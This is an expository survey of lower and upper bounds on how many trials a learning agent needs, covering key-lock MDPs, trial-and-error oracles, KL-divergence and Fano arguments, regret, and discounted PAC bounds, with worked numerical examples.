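In *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Langford describes a version of the chain that he calls a key-lock MDP. The states form a line, and in each state one action leads to the next state while all the others lead back to the beginning. Only the last transition gives a reward. The agent can see its current state, so it knows how far along the line it is.

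A common way to explore such an environment is to take a random action with probability β and otherwise the action that currently looks best. Langford reports that in some MDPs, with probability at least 1/2, this "β-greedy" strategy needs on the order of A^S explorations to find a near-optimal policy. The proof uses the key-lock MDP, where an agent acting at random has to make every correct choice in a row because one wrong choice sends it back to the start.

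Algorithms that keep track of what they haven't tried avoid this. Explicit-Explore-or-Exploit, which builds a model of the environment and uses it to decide whether to explore, needs about S²A explorations. Delayed Q-learning, which stores only a value for each action in each state, needs about SA. For every algorithm there is some MDP that requires on the order of SA, so no algorithm improves on Delayed Q-learning in its dependence on S and A, apart from logarithmic factors. (Its dependence on ε and on the length of a trial is worse than that of Explicit-Explore-or-Exploit.)

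With A = 10 and S = 6, random exploration of the key lock takes about a million attempts, the same as for the tree. That number is a minimax lower bound only for the tree, where every agent needs about that many attempts. An agent with a better method can open the key lock in about 60 attempts.

### Search without a map

So far the agent has returned to the start after every failure. Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, remove this reset. Their agent knows which state it is in and which actions are available, but learns where an action leads only by trying it. Each action always has the same effect, and every state can be reached from every other, so there are no traps. Since there is only one long trial, Koenig and Simmons count steps rather than trials.

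Their hard environment has states numbered from 1 to n, with the start at 1 and the goal at n. From state i the agent can move forward to state i + 1 or back to any lower-numbered state. All untried actions look alike, so in the worst case the agent tries every backward action before the forward one. An action that leads from state i back to state j costs one step, plus i − j more to return. Adding these up, and including the final step forward, the agent spends

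$$\sum_{m=1}^{i-1} (1 + m) + 1 \;=\; \frac{i(i+1)}{2}$$

steps on getting past state i. The sum of this over the states from 1 to n − 1 is n³/6 − n/6, the number that Koenig and Simmons give. For 100 states it is 166,650 steps, although a route of 99 steps leads straight to the goal. An agent that picks randomly among its untried actions saves only about half of this on average, since it tries each backward action before the forward one with probability 1/2.

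A simple agent achieves this growth rate. Koenig and Simmons study a version of Q-learning that stores, for each action in each state, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. The agent builds no map and plans no further than the next action, yet it reaches the goal in on the order of n³ steps in the worst case. Planning can't improve the growth rate in the hard environment, because the agent can plan only through states it has already explored.

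A map does help in some other environments. Koenig and Simmons add one to Q-learning and have the agent take the shortest known route to the next untried action. The agent with the map is never slower than the one without it, as long as both break ties in the same way. In one environment, Q-learning can need about n³/16 steps, while the agent with the map needs at most about 3n²/8. For n = 101, their exact formulas give 62,475 and 3,974 steps. This roughly sixteenfold difference does not show in the worst case over all environments, where the number of steps grows at the same rate for both agents.

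The n³ in this result is polynomial, unlike A^H, but n is the number of states, and the six-digit tree has more than a million of them. Such a bound is useful only when there are few states.

### Getting lost on the way to the goal

In a stochastic shortest-path problem, each action has a cost and moves the agent at random, and the trial ends only at the goal. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Reaching Goals is Hard*, ask how many samples an agent needs to learn a policy whose expected cost from the start is within ε of the best. Let B be the expected cost of the best policy from the worst starting state. For any algorithm that meets the requirement with high probability, there is an environment in which it needs at least on the order of

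$$\frac{A^{\min(\lfloor B \rfloor,\; S-3)}}{\varepsilon}$$

samples. With A = 10, B = 6, at least nine states and ε = 0.1, that is ten million, constant factors aside.

The exponential comes from states that the agent hardly ever visits. If there are N such states and the agent hasn't learned what to do in them, it may need about A^N steps to get out, much like a random agent on the key lock. If the agent ends up there with probability p in each trial, this adds p·A^N to its expected number of steps. To keep that increase within ε, the agent has to learn what to do in these states if p is larger than ε/A^N. An event with probability ε/A^N happens only about once in A^N/ε trials, so the agent needs about that many trials to tell whether these states are rare enough to ignore.

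With a simulator, the exponential disappears because the agent no longer has to wait to reach a rare state. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues show that the agent then needs on the order of SAB³/(c_min·ε²) samples, where c_min is the lowest cost of any action.

This formula becomes infinite if some action is free, and an example in the paper confirms that no finite number of samples may be enough in that case. One action leads to the goal at a cost of 1/2, and another costs nothing and seems to leave the agent where it is. If the agent takes at most n samples, the free action might have a 1/n chance of leading to the goal, which would make repeating it the best policy. Or it might have a 1/n chance of leading to a state from which reaching the goal costs 1, which would make repeating it a mistake. With n samples, the agent has a considerable chance of never seeing the difference.

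The exponential term disappears without a simulator if, in every state, the agent has an action that leads straight to the goal at a fixed cost J. An agent that gets lost then incurs a cost of at most J instead of A^N, so it can safely ignore accidents with a probability well below ε/J. In the lower bound, a term of order J/ε replaces the exponential one. For J = 100 and ε = 0.1, J/ε is 1,000. A second term, for learning about the states that are easy to reach, stays much the same as with a simulator.

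Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs only a polynomial number of samples when there is an exit. The main difficulty is deciding when to take the exit. Many learning algorithms are optimistic, meaning they take the action with the best value consistent with the data so far. The exit is no better than the best policy, so an optimistic agent may never choose it. The algorithm therefore uses fixed rules for when to leave. For example, the agent leaves when it has spent a set number of steps without reaching the goal, or when the number of times it has tried some action reaches a power of two and its estimates are due for an update. One term in the algorithm's sample count grows as J⁴, while the lower bound grows only in proportion to J, and the paper leaves open how much of this gap can be closed.

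An action that takes the agent back to the start can play a similar role. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path*, Cai, Ma and Du (2022) give the agent such a reset in every state. The agent must find every state it can reach within L steps on average while passing only through other such states, and learn a good route to each. The lower bound is of the order of LSA/ε², where S counts only these nearby states and ε is the permitted excess in route length as a fraction of L. Their algorithm nearly matches this bound if the number of nearby states grows polynomially with L. In the six-digit tree this number grows tenfold with each step, so even an agent that can always return to the start faces an exponential search.

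### When an oracle names one violated constraint

The chain lock reveals the position of the first mistake. *On the Complexity of Trial and Error* (Bei, Chen and Zhang, 2012) studies problems where the agent learns even less about a mistake and a solution must satisfy many hidden constraints. The agent proposes a complete solution. If it is wrong, an oracle returns the index of one violated constraint, such as "constraint 3", but not its content. If several constraints are violated, the oracle may return any of them, and the bounds must hold for the least helpful choice. The paper compares this with a drug trial in which the patient gets a headache and nobody knows which ingredient caused it.

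Trials and computation are counted separately. The agent can also call a second oracle that solves the ordinary version of the problem, with all constraints visible, to isolate the effect of not knowing the constraints.

This small amount of feedback is enough for many problems. One is SAT, where the agent must set n true-or-false variables so that each of m clauses is true. A clause is a list of variables and negated variables, at least one of which must be true. For each hidden clause, the agent can keep a list of the 2n entries it might contain. When the oracle names a violated clause, that clause can't contain any entry that was true in the proposed solution, so the agent deletes those entries from the clause's list. The agent then proposes a solution that makes at least one entry on every list true, so each further failure deletes at least one more entry.

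The first failure on a clause deletes n entries, and each later failure deletes at least one. If the problem has a solution, no clause is empty, so the oracle can name each clause at most n times and the agent succeeds within mn + 1 trials. For 30 variables and 100 clauses, this is 3,001 trials, compared with about a billion possible solutions. Bei and colleagues prove an upper bound of order mn and show that it is the best possible when m is at least of order n². With fewer clauses, their lower bound is of order m^(3/2).

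The agent can find a solution this way without learning what the clauses are. Identifying the hidden formula, or even another formula with the same solutions, takes exponentially longer. A lower bound on learning everything about an environment therefore doesn't apply to succeeding in it.

In sorting, even the least helpful answer can be informative. The agent proposes an order for n items, and the oracle names one pair that is in the wrong order. There are n! possible orders. Bei and colleagues use a theorem from earlier work, which says that the agent can always propose an order that leaves fewer than 8/11 of the remaining possible orders, whichever pair the oracle names. For ten items, 47 failures reduce 3,628,800 possible orders to one, so the agent needs at most 48 trials. In general it needs on the order of n log n trials, and no algorithm can improve on this growth rate.

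Stable matching is slightly harder. The agent has to pair n men with n women whose preferences it doesn't know, and the oracle returns a man and a woman who prefer each other to their assigned partners. This takes at least on the order of n² trials and at most on the order of n² log n. Bei and colleagues prove the lower bounds for stable matching and SAT without Yao's principle. For each randomised algorithm that uses too few trials, they find problems that the algorithm can't tell apart and that have no solution in common.

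The extra computation is also manageable in all these problems. The same is true of finding a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and of finding the core of a cooperative game.

Other problems need few trials, but hiding the input makes them much harder to compute. *Graph isomorphism* asks whether two networks are the same apart from their labels, and *group isomorphism* asks the corresponding question about groups in algebra. An agent with a SAT oracle can solve the hidden versions with on the order of n⁶ and n² trials respectively. When one group is a known cyclic group of prime order and all information is visible, comparing multiplication tables solves group isomorphism quickly. But Bei and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm for the hidden version of this case, without the oracle, would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists believe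 to be false.

In *On the complexity of trial and error for constraint satisfaction problems*, Ivanyos, Kulkarni and colleagues (2014) explain where this extra difficulty comes from. Their simplest example is 1SAT, where each constraint fixes a single variable as true or false. The problem is trivial when the constraints are visible. It remains easy if the oracle names the violated constraint and its variable, because the agent then knows that variable has the wrong value.

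If the oracle names only the constraint, hidden 1SAT becomes NP-hard. As in the method for SAT above, the agent has a list of entries that each constraint might contain, and it has to propose a solution that makes at least one entry on every list true. Each list works like a clause, so choosing the next trial can be as hard as SAT. But the agent still needs at most mn + 1 trials. Ivanyos and colleagues prove more generally that, for a large class of problems, solving the hidden version is as hard as solving a richer problem with visible constraints, up to polynomial factors. If the agent knows that no constraint appears twice, hidden 1SAT is easy again, even when the oracle names only the constraint.

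In some problems the number of trials itself is exponential. Subset Sum asks for a selection from n numbers that adds up to a given total, and its hidden version requires on the order of 2^n trials. Since there are only 2^n selections, the oracle's answers are hardly more useful than a plain "wrong". Bei and colleagues also report, from follow-up work, that solving a hidden linear program with m constraints and n variables takes at least on the order of m^(n/2) trials. For 20 constraints and 10 variables, m^(n/2) is 3.2 million. Their algorithm for Nash equilibria avoids exponentially many trials by using the fact that every game has an equilibrium to construct trials whose failures are informative.

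## Statistical arguments: how many attempts it takes when outcomes are noisy

The counting arguments work because each failure rules out candidates. Suppose instead that the lock with 1,000 codes is worn, so that the right code opens it 60% of the time and every wrong code opens it half the time. The agent has to find the right code.

No observation on this lock rules out any code, because every record of successes and failures is possible whichever code is right. For example, when an agent enters one code ten times, the probability that the lock opens six times is 0.25 if the code is right and 0.21 if it is wrong. Counting histories gives a lower bound of only about ten trials, but the agent needs more than 100,000. Proving that larger bound requires a measure of how similar the data from two environments are.

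### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. Draw data from a distribution P, calculate how many times more probable the data are under P than under another distribution Q, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over many draws:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

For a single trial that succeeds with probability p in one environment and q in the other, this becomes

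$$\mathrm{kl}(p, q) = p \ln \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, a success contributes ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182 and a failure contributes ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223. Each happens half the time, so the average, which is the divergence kl(0.5, 0.6), is 0.0204. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, since kl(0.6, 0.5) is 0.0201.

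Two properties make the divergence useful for lower bounds. It adds up over independent trials, so 100 trials have 100 times the divergence of one. Reducing the data to a summary, such as a verdict, never increases it.

### Telling two environments apart

Suppose an agent enters the same code repeatedly, stops whenever it likes, and then declares whether the success rate is 0.5 or 0.6. In either case, its probability of being wrong must be at most 0.05. Let τ be the number of trials it makes.

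If the true rate is 0.5, the records of the two environments have a total divergence of E[τ] × kl(0.5, 0.6), where E[τ] is the average number of trials. The agent's verdict is a summary of its record. It declares "0.6" with probability at most 0.05 when the rate is 0.5, and with probability at least 0.95 when the rate is 0.6. These two probabilities have a divergence of at least kl(0.05, 0.95) = 2.65, and the records must have at least as much. Therefore

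$$E[\tau] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{kl}(0.05,\, 0.95)}{\mathrm{kl}(0.5,\, 0.6)} \;=\; \frac{2.65}{0.0204} \;\approx\; 130.$$

If the true rate is 0.6, the same calculation gives about 132.

An agent can come close to this by keeping a running total of the logarithms and stopping when the data are 19 times more probable under one rate than under the other. The total is then about 2.94 in favour of one rate, and that rate is the true one 95% of the time. The average total in favour of the truth is therefore 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65, which takes about 130 trials to reach at 0.0204 per trial. An agent that must fix the number of trials in advance needs about 265.

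The argument also covers agents that choose among many actions. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove that the divergence between an agent's records in two MDPs is a sum over states, actions and steps. Each term is the average number of times the agent takes that action in that state at that step, multiplied by the divergence between the two distributions of the next state. The agent's choices add no terms of their own, because it follows the same rule in both MDPs. So only actions whose effects differ between the MDPs help distinguish them.

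### Where 1/ε² comes from

If one success rate is 1/2 and the other is 1/2 + ε, the divergence per trial is

$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\tfrac12,\, \tfrac12 + \varepsilon\right) = -\tfrac12 \ln(1 - 4\varepsilon^2) \approx 2\varepsilon^2.$$

The term proportional to ε cancels because a success and a failure shift the evidence by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions, leaving only the small imbalance between them. Dividing 2.65 by 2ε² gives about 130 trials for ε = 0.1, 13,000 for ε = 0.01 and 1.3 million for ε = 0.001.

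The square depends on the noise. Chen and colleagues give the general upper limit

$$\mathrm{kl}(p, q) \le \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)},$$

whose denominator is the variance of a single outcome. When q is close to 0 or 1, the outcomes vary little and a small difference is easier to see. In the extreme case, one environment never produces some event and the other produces it with probability ε. A single occurrence then settles the question, so the number of trials grows as 1/ε. This is why the lower bound for an agent that might get lost on the way to the goal had ε in its denominator, not ε².

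### When guessing is nearly minimax

With few trials, these bounds can make learning look pointless. Suppose a lock has two codes, one with a success rate of (1 + g)/2 and the other with (1 − g)/2, and the agent doesn't know which is which. After n trials it has to name the better code. Whichever code the agent enters, a trial contributes a divergence of about 2g², so the total is about 2ng². Chen and colleagues' bound for two candidate distributions with a divergence of β puts the average chance of error at no less than (1 − √(β/2))/2. Here that is about

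$$\frac{1 - g\sqrt{n}}{2}.$$

With g = 0.01 and 100 trials, every agent errs with probability at least 0.45 for one of the two assignments. An agent that ignores the data and flips a coin errs with probability 0.5, so it is nearly minimax. If the class contains arbitrarily small values of g, the minimax error probability is 1/2 for any number of trials, so flipping a coin is exactly minimax.

However, this payoff counts every error equally, even when the two codes' success rates differ by only 0.01 and choosing the wrong one matters little. Multiplying the chance of error by g makes more sense, because it gives the average shortfall in success rate. The coin flip can then do very badly, because its average shortfall is 1/2 when one code always works and the other never does.

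An agent that enters each code n/2 times and picks the one with more successes does much better. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far averages stray from their expected values, it picks the wrong code with probability at most exp(−ng²/2). Its shortfall is therefore at most g·exp(−ng²/2), which peaks at about 0.61/√n when g = 1/√n. With 100 trials, the worst-case shortfall is at most about 0.061, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The lower bound for any agent is about 1/(8√n), or 0.0125 with 100 trials, so no agent's worst-case shortfall can shrink faster than 1/√n.

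The same agent also does well in many environments where its chance of error matters. If the codes differ by 0.4, its chance of picking the wrong one after 100 trials is below 0.04%. We can infer little about its performance in these environments from near-optimality in the worst case, because the worst case for naming the better code is always a pair of codes that are almost equally good.

### Fano's inequality: many candidates at once

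For more than two environments, a standard tool is *Fano's inequality*. Suppose there are M + 1 candidate distributions P₀, P₁, ..., P_M, with M at least 2, and the agent has to say which one produced its data. In the version that Chen and colleagues give, if

$$\frac{1}{M+1} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(P_j, P_0) \le \beta \ln M$$

for some β between 0 and 1, then the agent's average chance of error is at least

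$$\frac{\ln(M+1) - \ln 2}{\ln M} - \beta.$$

For large M, the fraction is close to 1, so the agent needs data with an average divergence close to ln M to identify the right candidate reliably.

A lock has 1,000 possible codes, and after each guess its display shows whether the code is higher than the guess. If the display is always right, ten trials are enough. Suppose instead that each answer is wrong with probability 0.4. Let P₀ describe a display that gives random answers, and let the 1,000 codes be the other candidates. Whatever the agent guesses, the divergence between any code and the random display is kl(0.6, 0.5) = 0.0201 per trial. By the inequality, an average error of at most 5% over the codes requires about 290 trials, or about 620 with a million codes. The noise multiplies the number of trials by roughly 30, but the requirement still grows only with the logarithm of the number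 of codes, because each answer gives information about all of them.

A trial on the worn lock, by contrast, provides evidence about only one code. Fano's inequality is awkward to apply there because KL(P_j, P₀) depends on how the agent behaves when code j is right, and it may then enter code j most of the time. Chen and colleagues prove a companion bound that uses KL(P₀, P_j) instead, so that all averages are taken in a single reference environment. For the worn lock, every code works half the time in that environment. The bound implies that after 24,000 trials an agent's average chance of error is still at least one half, counting the reference environment as an extra candidate. On a lock without noise, 500 trials are enough for an even chance of finding the right code.

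### Changing one action at a time

A more direct method compares the reference environment with one alternative for each action. Suppose the actions are K codes. In the reference environment, every code has a success rate of 1/2. In alternative j, code j has a success rate of 1/2 + ε and the rest stay at 1/2. In alternative j, the agent must recommend code j with probability at least 1 − δ.

Let p_j be the chance that the agent recommends code j in the reference environment. These chances add up to at most 1, so most of them are close to zero. For almost every code, the agent must therefore behave very differently in alternative j and in the reference environment. But the two differ only when the agent enters code j. If N_j is the number of times it does so, then, with averages taken in the reference environment,

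$$E[N_j] \cdot \mathrm{kl}\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12+\varepsilon\right) \;\ge\; \mathrm{kl}(p_j,\, 1-\delta) \;\ge\; (1-p_j) \ln\frac1\delta - \ln 2.$$

Adding up these inequalities over all K codes gives a lower bound on the total number of trials:

$$E[\tau] \;\ge\; \frac{(K-1)\ln(1/\delta) - K \ln 2}{\mathrm{kl}(1/2,\; 1/2+\varepsilon)}.$$

For K = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 113,000 trials. It is linear in K because the agent has to gather separate evidence about every code. The bound applies even to agents that adapt as they go. Adapting can't help much here because, in the reference environment, a code can look better than the others only by chance.

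### Building a hard MDP

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use this method to find how many trials an agent needs in an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps per trial. Their hard environments closely resemble the lock that the agent opens one digit at a time.

The agent moves through that lock's tree of digit sequences without noise, so it always knows where it is. After the last digit, it lands in a good or a bad state with probability 1/2 each, except that one digit after one particular sequence makes the good state slightly more likely. The agent stays in that state until the trial ends, receiving a reward of 1 per step if the state is good and 0 if it is bad.

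Payments continue for up to the order of H steps, so a small difference in probability can change the total reward by up to the order of H times that difference. An agent allowed to fall short by at most ε therefore has to detect a difference in probability of order ε/H. By the calculation above, this takes on the order of H²/ε² trials for each option.

Another factor of H comes from the waiting state where each trial begins. The agent can stay there for up to H/3 steps before it starts typing, and the special digit has an advantage at only one time step. Each combination of starting time and code is therefore a separate option, and there are at least HSA/12 of them. Rewards begin only after the latest possible arrival, so the agent loses nothing by waiting.

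Changing one option at a time then yields the bound

$$E[\tau] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{3456} \cdot \frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

For a three-digit lock, the tree has 111 states, and the waiting, good and bad states bring S to 114. With H = 9, there are three starting times and three steps that can earn reward. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the advantage raises the chance of success from 50% to 56.7%, and the formula gives a minimum of about 72,000 trials. The constant 1/3456 in the formula comes from rounding several quantities down. Without this rounding, the proof gives a minimum of about 253,000 trials.

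The theorem assumes that ε ≤ H/24, that δ ≤ 1/16, and that a trial is at least three times as long as a path through the tree. If trials are shorter, a term of about A^(H/3−2) replaces S, and the bound becomes exponential in H, as in the search for a single rewarded path. The effects of actions must also be able to vary with the step number. If they are the same at every step, the waiting state no longer strengthens the bound, and H³ becomes H².

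Unlike earlier proofs, this one covers agents that recommend randomised policies and choose when to stop. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* derives these results using divergences. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) instead compares the likelihoods of the same data under nearly identical MDPs. With few samples, the ratio of the likelihoods can't be very small, so an outcome that is highly probable in one MDP is also fairly probable in the others.

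### Regret: the worst gap depends on the number of trials

A wrong choice in these environments costs an agent about H times the advantage of the special digit. If the advantage is large, the agent loses a lot on each trial but soon finds the right option. If it is tiny, the agent may never find the right option but loses little by missing it. An advantage of Δ takes on the order of HSA/Δ² trials to find. With T trials in total, the worst value is therefore around √(HSA/T), which is just too small for the agent to detect reliably. Its regret is then of the order of

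$$T \cdot H \cdot \sqrt{\frac{HSA}{T}} = \sqrt{H^3 S A T}.$$

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove this bound with a constant of 1/(48√6) for T ≥ HSA. For the noisy three-digit lock, the regret is at least about 7,800 over a million trials and 78,000 over 100 million. The average regret per trial falls from 0.0078 to 0.00078, but the proof uses a different environment in each case, because the advantage that forces the most regret shrinks as T grows.

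Chen and colleagues prove the same growth rate with a simpler environment. One state pays 1 per step until the agent drops out of it for good. Every action carries a risk of about 1/H of dropping out, and at each step one action is slightly safer than the rest. With H = 10, let the risk be 10% for most actions, 9.5% for one fixed action and 9% for the best. When there are ten actions, the agent's chance of choosing a wrong one at any given step, averaged over the possible environments, remains at least one third for more than 500 trials. Combining S/2 copies of this environment gives a lower bound of order

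$$\min\left\{\sqrt{H^3 S A T},\; H T\right\}$$

for every number of trials T. (The probabilities stay fixed throughout, unlike in problems where an adversary chooses the rewards.) While T is below about HSA, the second term is smaller, and the minimax regret grows in proportion to the number of trials. Random choices are then within a constant factor of the best guarantee, just as with two codes and too few trials. For the three-digit lock, this phase lasts on the order of 10,000 trials.

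An agent without resets has to find its own way back to earlier states to study them further. For this setting, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues cite a lower bound by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) of order √(DSAT), where T now counts single actions. The *diameter* D is the average number of steps the quickest policy takes between the two states that are farthest apart. With resets, the agent can get from any reachable state to any other within about 2H steps, so H plays roughly the role of D. Substituting H for D and HT for the number of actions gives √(H²SAT), which is the correct rate when the effects of actions don't depend on the step within a trial. When they do, each state behaves like H different states, and the rate rises to √(H³SAT). A trap makes the diameter infinite, so regret guarantees based on the diameter don't apply to environments with traps.

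### Discounted rewards

Another way to handle a single endless run is to *discount* rewards, so that a reward k steps from now counts γ^k as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. Most of the weight then falls on the next 1/(1 − γ) steps. Theorems for this setting bound the number of time steps, rather than trials, in which the agent's expected future reward is more than ε below the best possible.

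Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, show that for every agent there is an MDP in which, with probability at least δ, the number of such steps is at least of the order of

$$\frac{S A}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^3} \ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

For γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is a million.

The hard MDP in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* has four states. In one of them the agent chooses an action, which leads to a rewarding or an unrewarding state with almost equal probability. The agent stays there for a long time before it can choose again. By an earlier theorem of Mannor and Tsitsiklis on choosing among K actions, learning which action is best requires trying each action on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) times. The fourth state adds a delay of about 1/(1 − γ) steps before each choice. The agent can't do anything wrong during the delay, but if it is going to choose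 badly afterward, its expected future reward is already too low at every step of the delay, which adds the third factor of 1/(1 − γ).

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues cite a bound of the same order for agents with a simulator. So a simulator doesn't improve the growth rate for this class, although it removed the exponential term for agents that might get lost. The difficulty here comes from the noise, which is the same however the agent reaches a state.

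### Which bounds have matching algorithms

In the following table, "matching" means up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| Requirement | Lower bound | Matching algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Find a policy within ε of the best, effects vary by step | SAH³ ln(1/δ)/ε² trials | BPI-UCBVI, for small ε |
| The same, effects don't vary by step | SAH² ln(1/δ)/ε² trials | ORLC, for small ε |
| Low regret over T trials, effects vary by step | min{√(SAH³T), HT} | MVP |
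| Discounted rewards, few steps more than ε short of the best | SA ln(1/δ)/(ε²(1 − γ)³) steps | A version of UCRL, if each action has at most two possible next states |

MVP, which Chen and colleagues analyse in their 2026 monograph, closes the gap that UCB-VI leaves when there are fewer trials. Like UCB-VI, it is *model-based*, meaning that it estimates how the environment works and plans with the estimate. Chen and colleagues report that model-based algorithms are now optimal, up to logarithmic factors, even when data are scarce, whether the data come from a simulator, trial and error, or a fixed set of past records.

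Many common *model-free* algorithms, which learn the values of actions without estimating the environment, are not optimal in some regimes. For one of them, Chen and colleagues prove a regret bound larger than the lower bound by a factor of H. It is an open question whether any model-free algorithm can be optimal in all regimes and still use less memory. According to the monograph, exact limits are known for several major kinds of MDP but not for all, and sharp results mostly concern small, finite sets of states and actions. Most practical problems have too many states to list.

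For discounted rewards, Lattimore and Hutter believed that their restriction to two next states was unnecessary. Without it, their guarantee was worse by about a factor of S.

### N arbitrary environments

All these bounds use the structure of MDPs, in which the agent can return to the same state and try again. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) drops this structure. The agent knows only that the true environment is one of N candidates, whose responses may depend on the entire history of actions and observations. No history occurs twice, so the agent can't estimate probabilities by repeating a situation. Rewards are discounted, and sample complexity is again the number of steps at which the agent falls more than ε short of the optimal value.

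The MERL algorithm finds the two remaining candidates and the policy for which the predicted rewards differ most. If the difference exceeds ε/4, MERL follows that policy for a while and compares the reward it gets with both predictions. At least one prediction must be noticeably wrong on average, and MERL discards a candidate once its accumulated errors are too large to be due to chance. If no difference exceeds ε/4, the remaining candidates all predict similar rewards, so the agent can safely act as if any one of them were true.

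With high probability, the number of steps at which MERL falls short is at most of the order of

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3} \ln^2 \frac{N}{\delta\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},$$

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. For fixed tolerances it grows as N log² N. The constants in the proof are very large, starting with a factor of 65,536, and the computation needed to choose the policies may be enormous.

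Lattimore and colleagues show that the dependence on N is unavoidable in general. Their lower bound uses N environments with the same four states and N actions, where a different action is slightly better in each. Trying one action gives no information about the others, and the learner needs at least on the order of N ln(1/δ)/(ε²(1 − γ)³) steps.

The upper bound can be far too high for particular classes. Covering all MDPs with S states to within a small error takes a number of candidates exponential in S, but known algorithms need a number of steps at most quadratic in S. Every observed transition provides evidence about a large share of the candidates, just as every answer from the noisy display provides evidence about all the codes.

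An infinite class can still have a finite bound if it is *compact*. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in expected reward that any policy can produce after any history. In a compact class, finitely many balls of radius ε cover all the environments. A version of MERL tests whole balls instead of single environments, and the number of balls replaces N in the bound.

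Without compactness there may be no finite bound. Lattimore and colleagues give the class of all computable environments as an example. The lock whose code can be any whole number is a simpler case. Each possible code rewards a different entry, so no finite number of balls with a small radius can cover them all. Trying the numbers in order still opens the lock eventually, but *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) notes that for some countably infinite classes of deterministic environments, no agent acts optimally even in the limit.

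These theorems also count mistakes in a flawed way, as Lattimore and colleagues point out. At each step, the theorems compare the agent with the best it could still do from its current position. An agent that walks into a trap, where every action earns nothing, makes one serious mistake and is never suboptimal again. In some classes of environments, the agent with the fewest suboptimal steps would therefore go straight into the trap.

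## How the permitted error changes the number of trials

On a lock with 1,000 codes, an agent that may fail 10% of the time (δ = 10%) must be allowed 900 trials. Reducing δ to 1% adds 90 trials, and reducing it to 0.1% adds only nine more. In noisy problems, each tenfold reduction in δ adds roughly the same number of trials, and no finite number of trials reduces δ to zero.

| Problem | Trials | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
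|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a lock with N = 1,000 codes within a fixed budget | (1 − δ)N | 900 | 990 | 999 |
| The same, for an agent that forgets its failures | about N ln(1/δ) | 2,302 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| Decide whether a success rate is 1/2 or 1/2 + ε, for ε = 0.1 | about ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) | 86 | 221 | 338 |
| The same, for ε = 0.01 | about ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) | 8,800 | 22,500 | 34,500 |

(The figures in the last two rows are lower bounds on the average number of trials when the true rate is 1/2. They come from the exact divergences, which the formula approximates well when δ is small.)

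On the lock, each new code subtracts 1/N from the chance of failure, so an agent that remembers its failed codes can leave δN codes untried. An agent with no memory that enters a random code every time may repeat codes, so each trial multiplies its chance of failure by 1 − 1/N. After T trials the chance is about e^(−T/N), which falls to δ when T is about N ln(1/δ).

To be wrong with probability δ when trials are noisy, an agent has to wait until the data are roughly 1/δ times more probable under one rate than under the other. Here too, each trial multiplies this ratio by about the same factor on average, so for ε = 0.1 every tenfold reduction in δ takes about 113 more trials. Squaring δ, for example from 0.01 to 0.0001, therefore only doubles the number of trials. Halving ε quadruples it, because the natural logarithm of the factor is about 2ε².

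### A fixed budget and an expected number

RL Theory's lecture notes include a "needle lemma" about finding the single nonzero entry in an array of length k. An algorithm that succeeds with probability at least p needs, for some position of the entry, an expected number of queries of at least

$$p\left(\frac{k+1}{2} - \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

For k = 1,000 and p = 0.9, this is about 450, half the budget of 900 that the agent needs on the lock.

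An agent that sometimes gives up at once shows why both numbers are right. With probability 0.1 it makes no trials, and otherwise it works through a shuffled list until the lock opens. It succeeds 90% of the time and makes 0.9 × 500.5 = 450.45 trials on average. (The lemma's bound is slightly lower because an algorithm can name the last remaining entry without trying it.) But this agent sometimes makes 1,000 trials, so it can exceed a budget of 900. An agent that always stops after 900 failures stays within that budget but makes about 495 trials on average.

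The notes leave the proof as an exercise, but for the lock it is short. Let the code be uniformly random, and let a deterministic agent stop after T different failures. It succeeds with probability T/N, after (T + 1)/2 trials on average, and otherwise makes T trials. Therefore

$$\frac{\text{expected trials}}{\text{chance of success}} \;=\; \frac{T+1}{2} + \left(\frac{N}{T} - 1\right)T \;=\; N - \frac{T-1}{2}.$$

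This ratio is smallest when T = N, where it equals (N + 1)/2, because an agent that stops earlier can use up its trials without opening the lock. Since no deterministic agent has a ratio below (N + 1)/2, no mixture of them does either. By Yao's principle, an agent that opens every lock with probability at least p therefore needs at least p(N + 1)/2 trials in expectation on some lock.

Blais and Brody (2019), in *Optimal Separation and Strong Direct Sum for Randomized Query Complexity*, define the query cost of an algorithm that looks up entries of an unknown input as the largest number of entries it ever reads, over all inputs and random draws. They define its average query cost as the expected number of entries it reads on the worst input.

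When the permitted error is large, the worst-case number of queries can be much larger than the average. In an example from Ben-David and Blais, an algorithm must determine whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. If it leaves even one bit unread, it can only guess. With 1,000 bits, it must therefore sometimes read all of them to be right 51% of the time on every list. But it can do this by reading the whole list with probability 0.02 and guessing otherwise, which takes only 20 queries on average.

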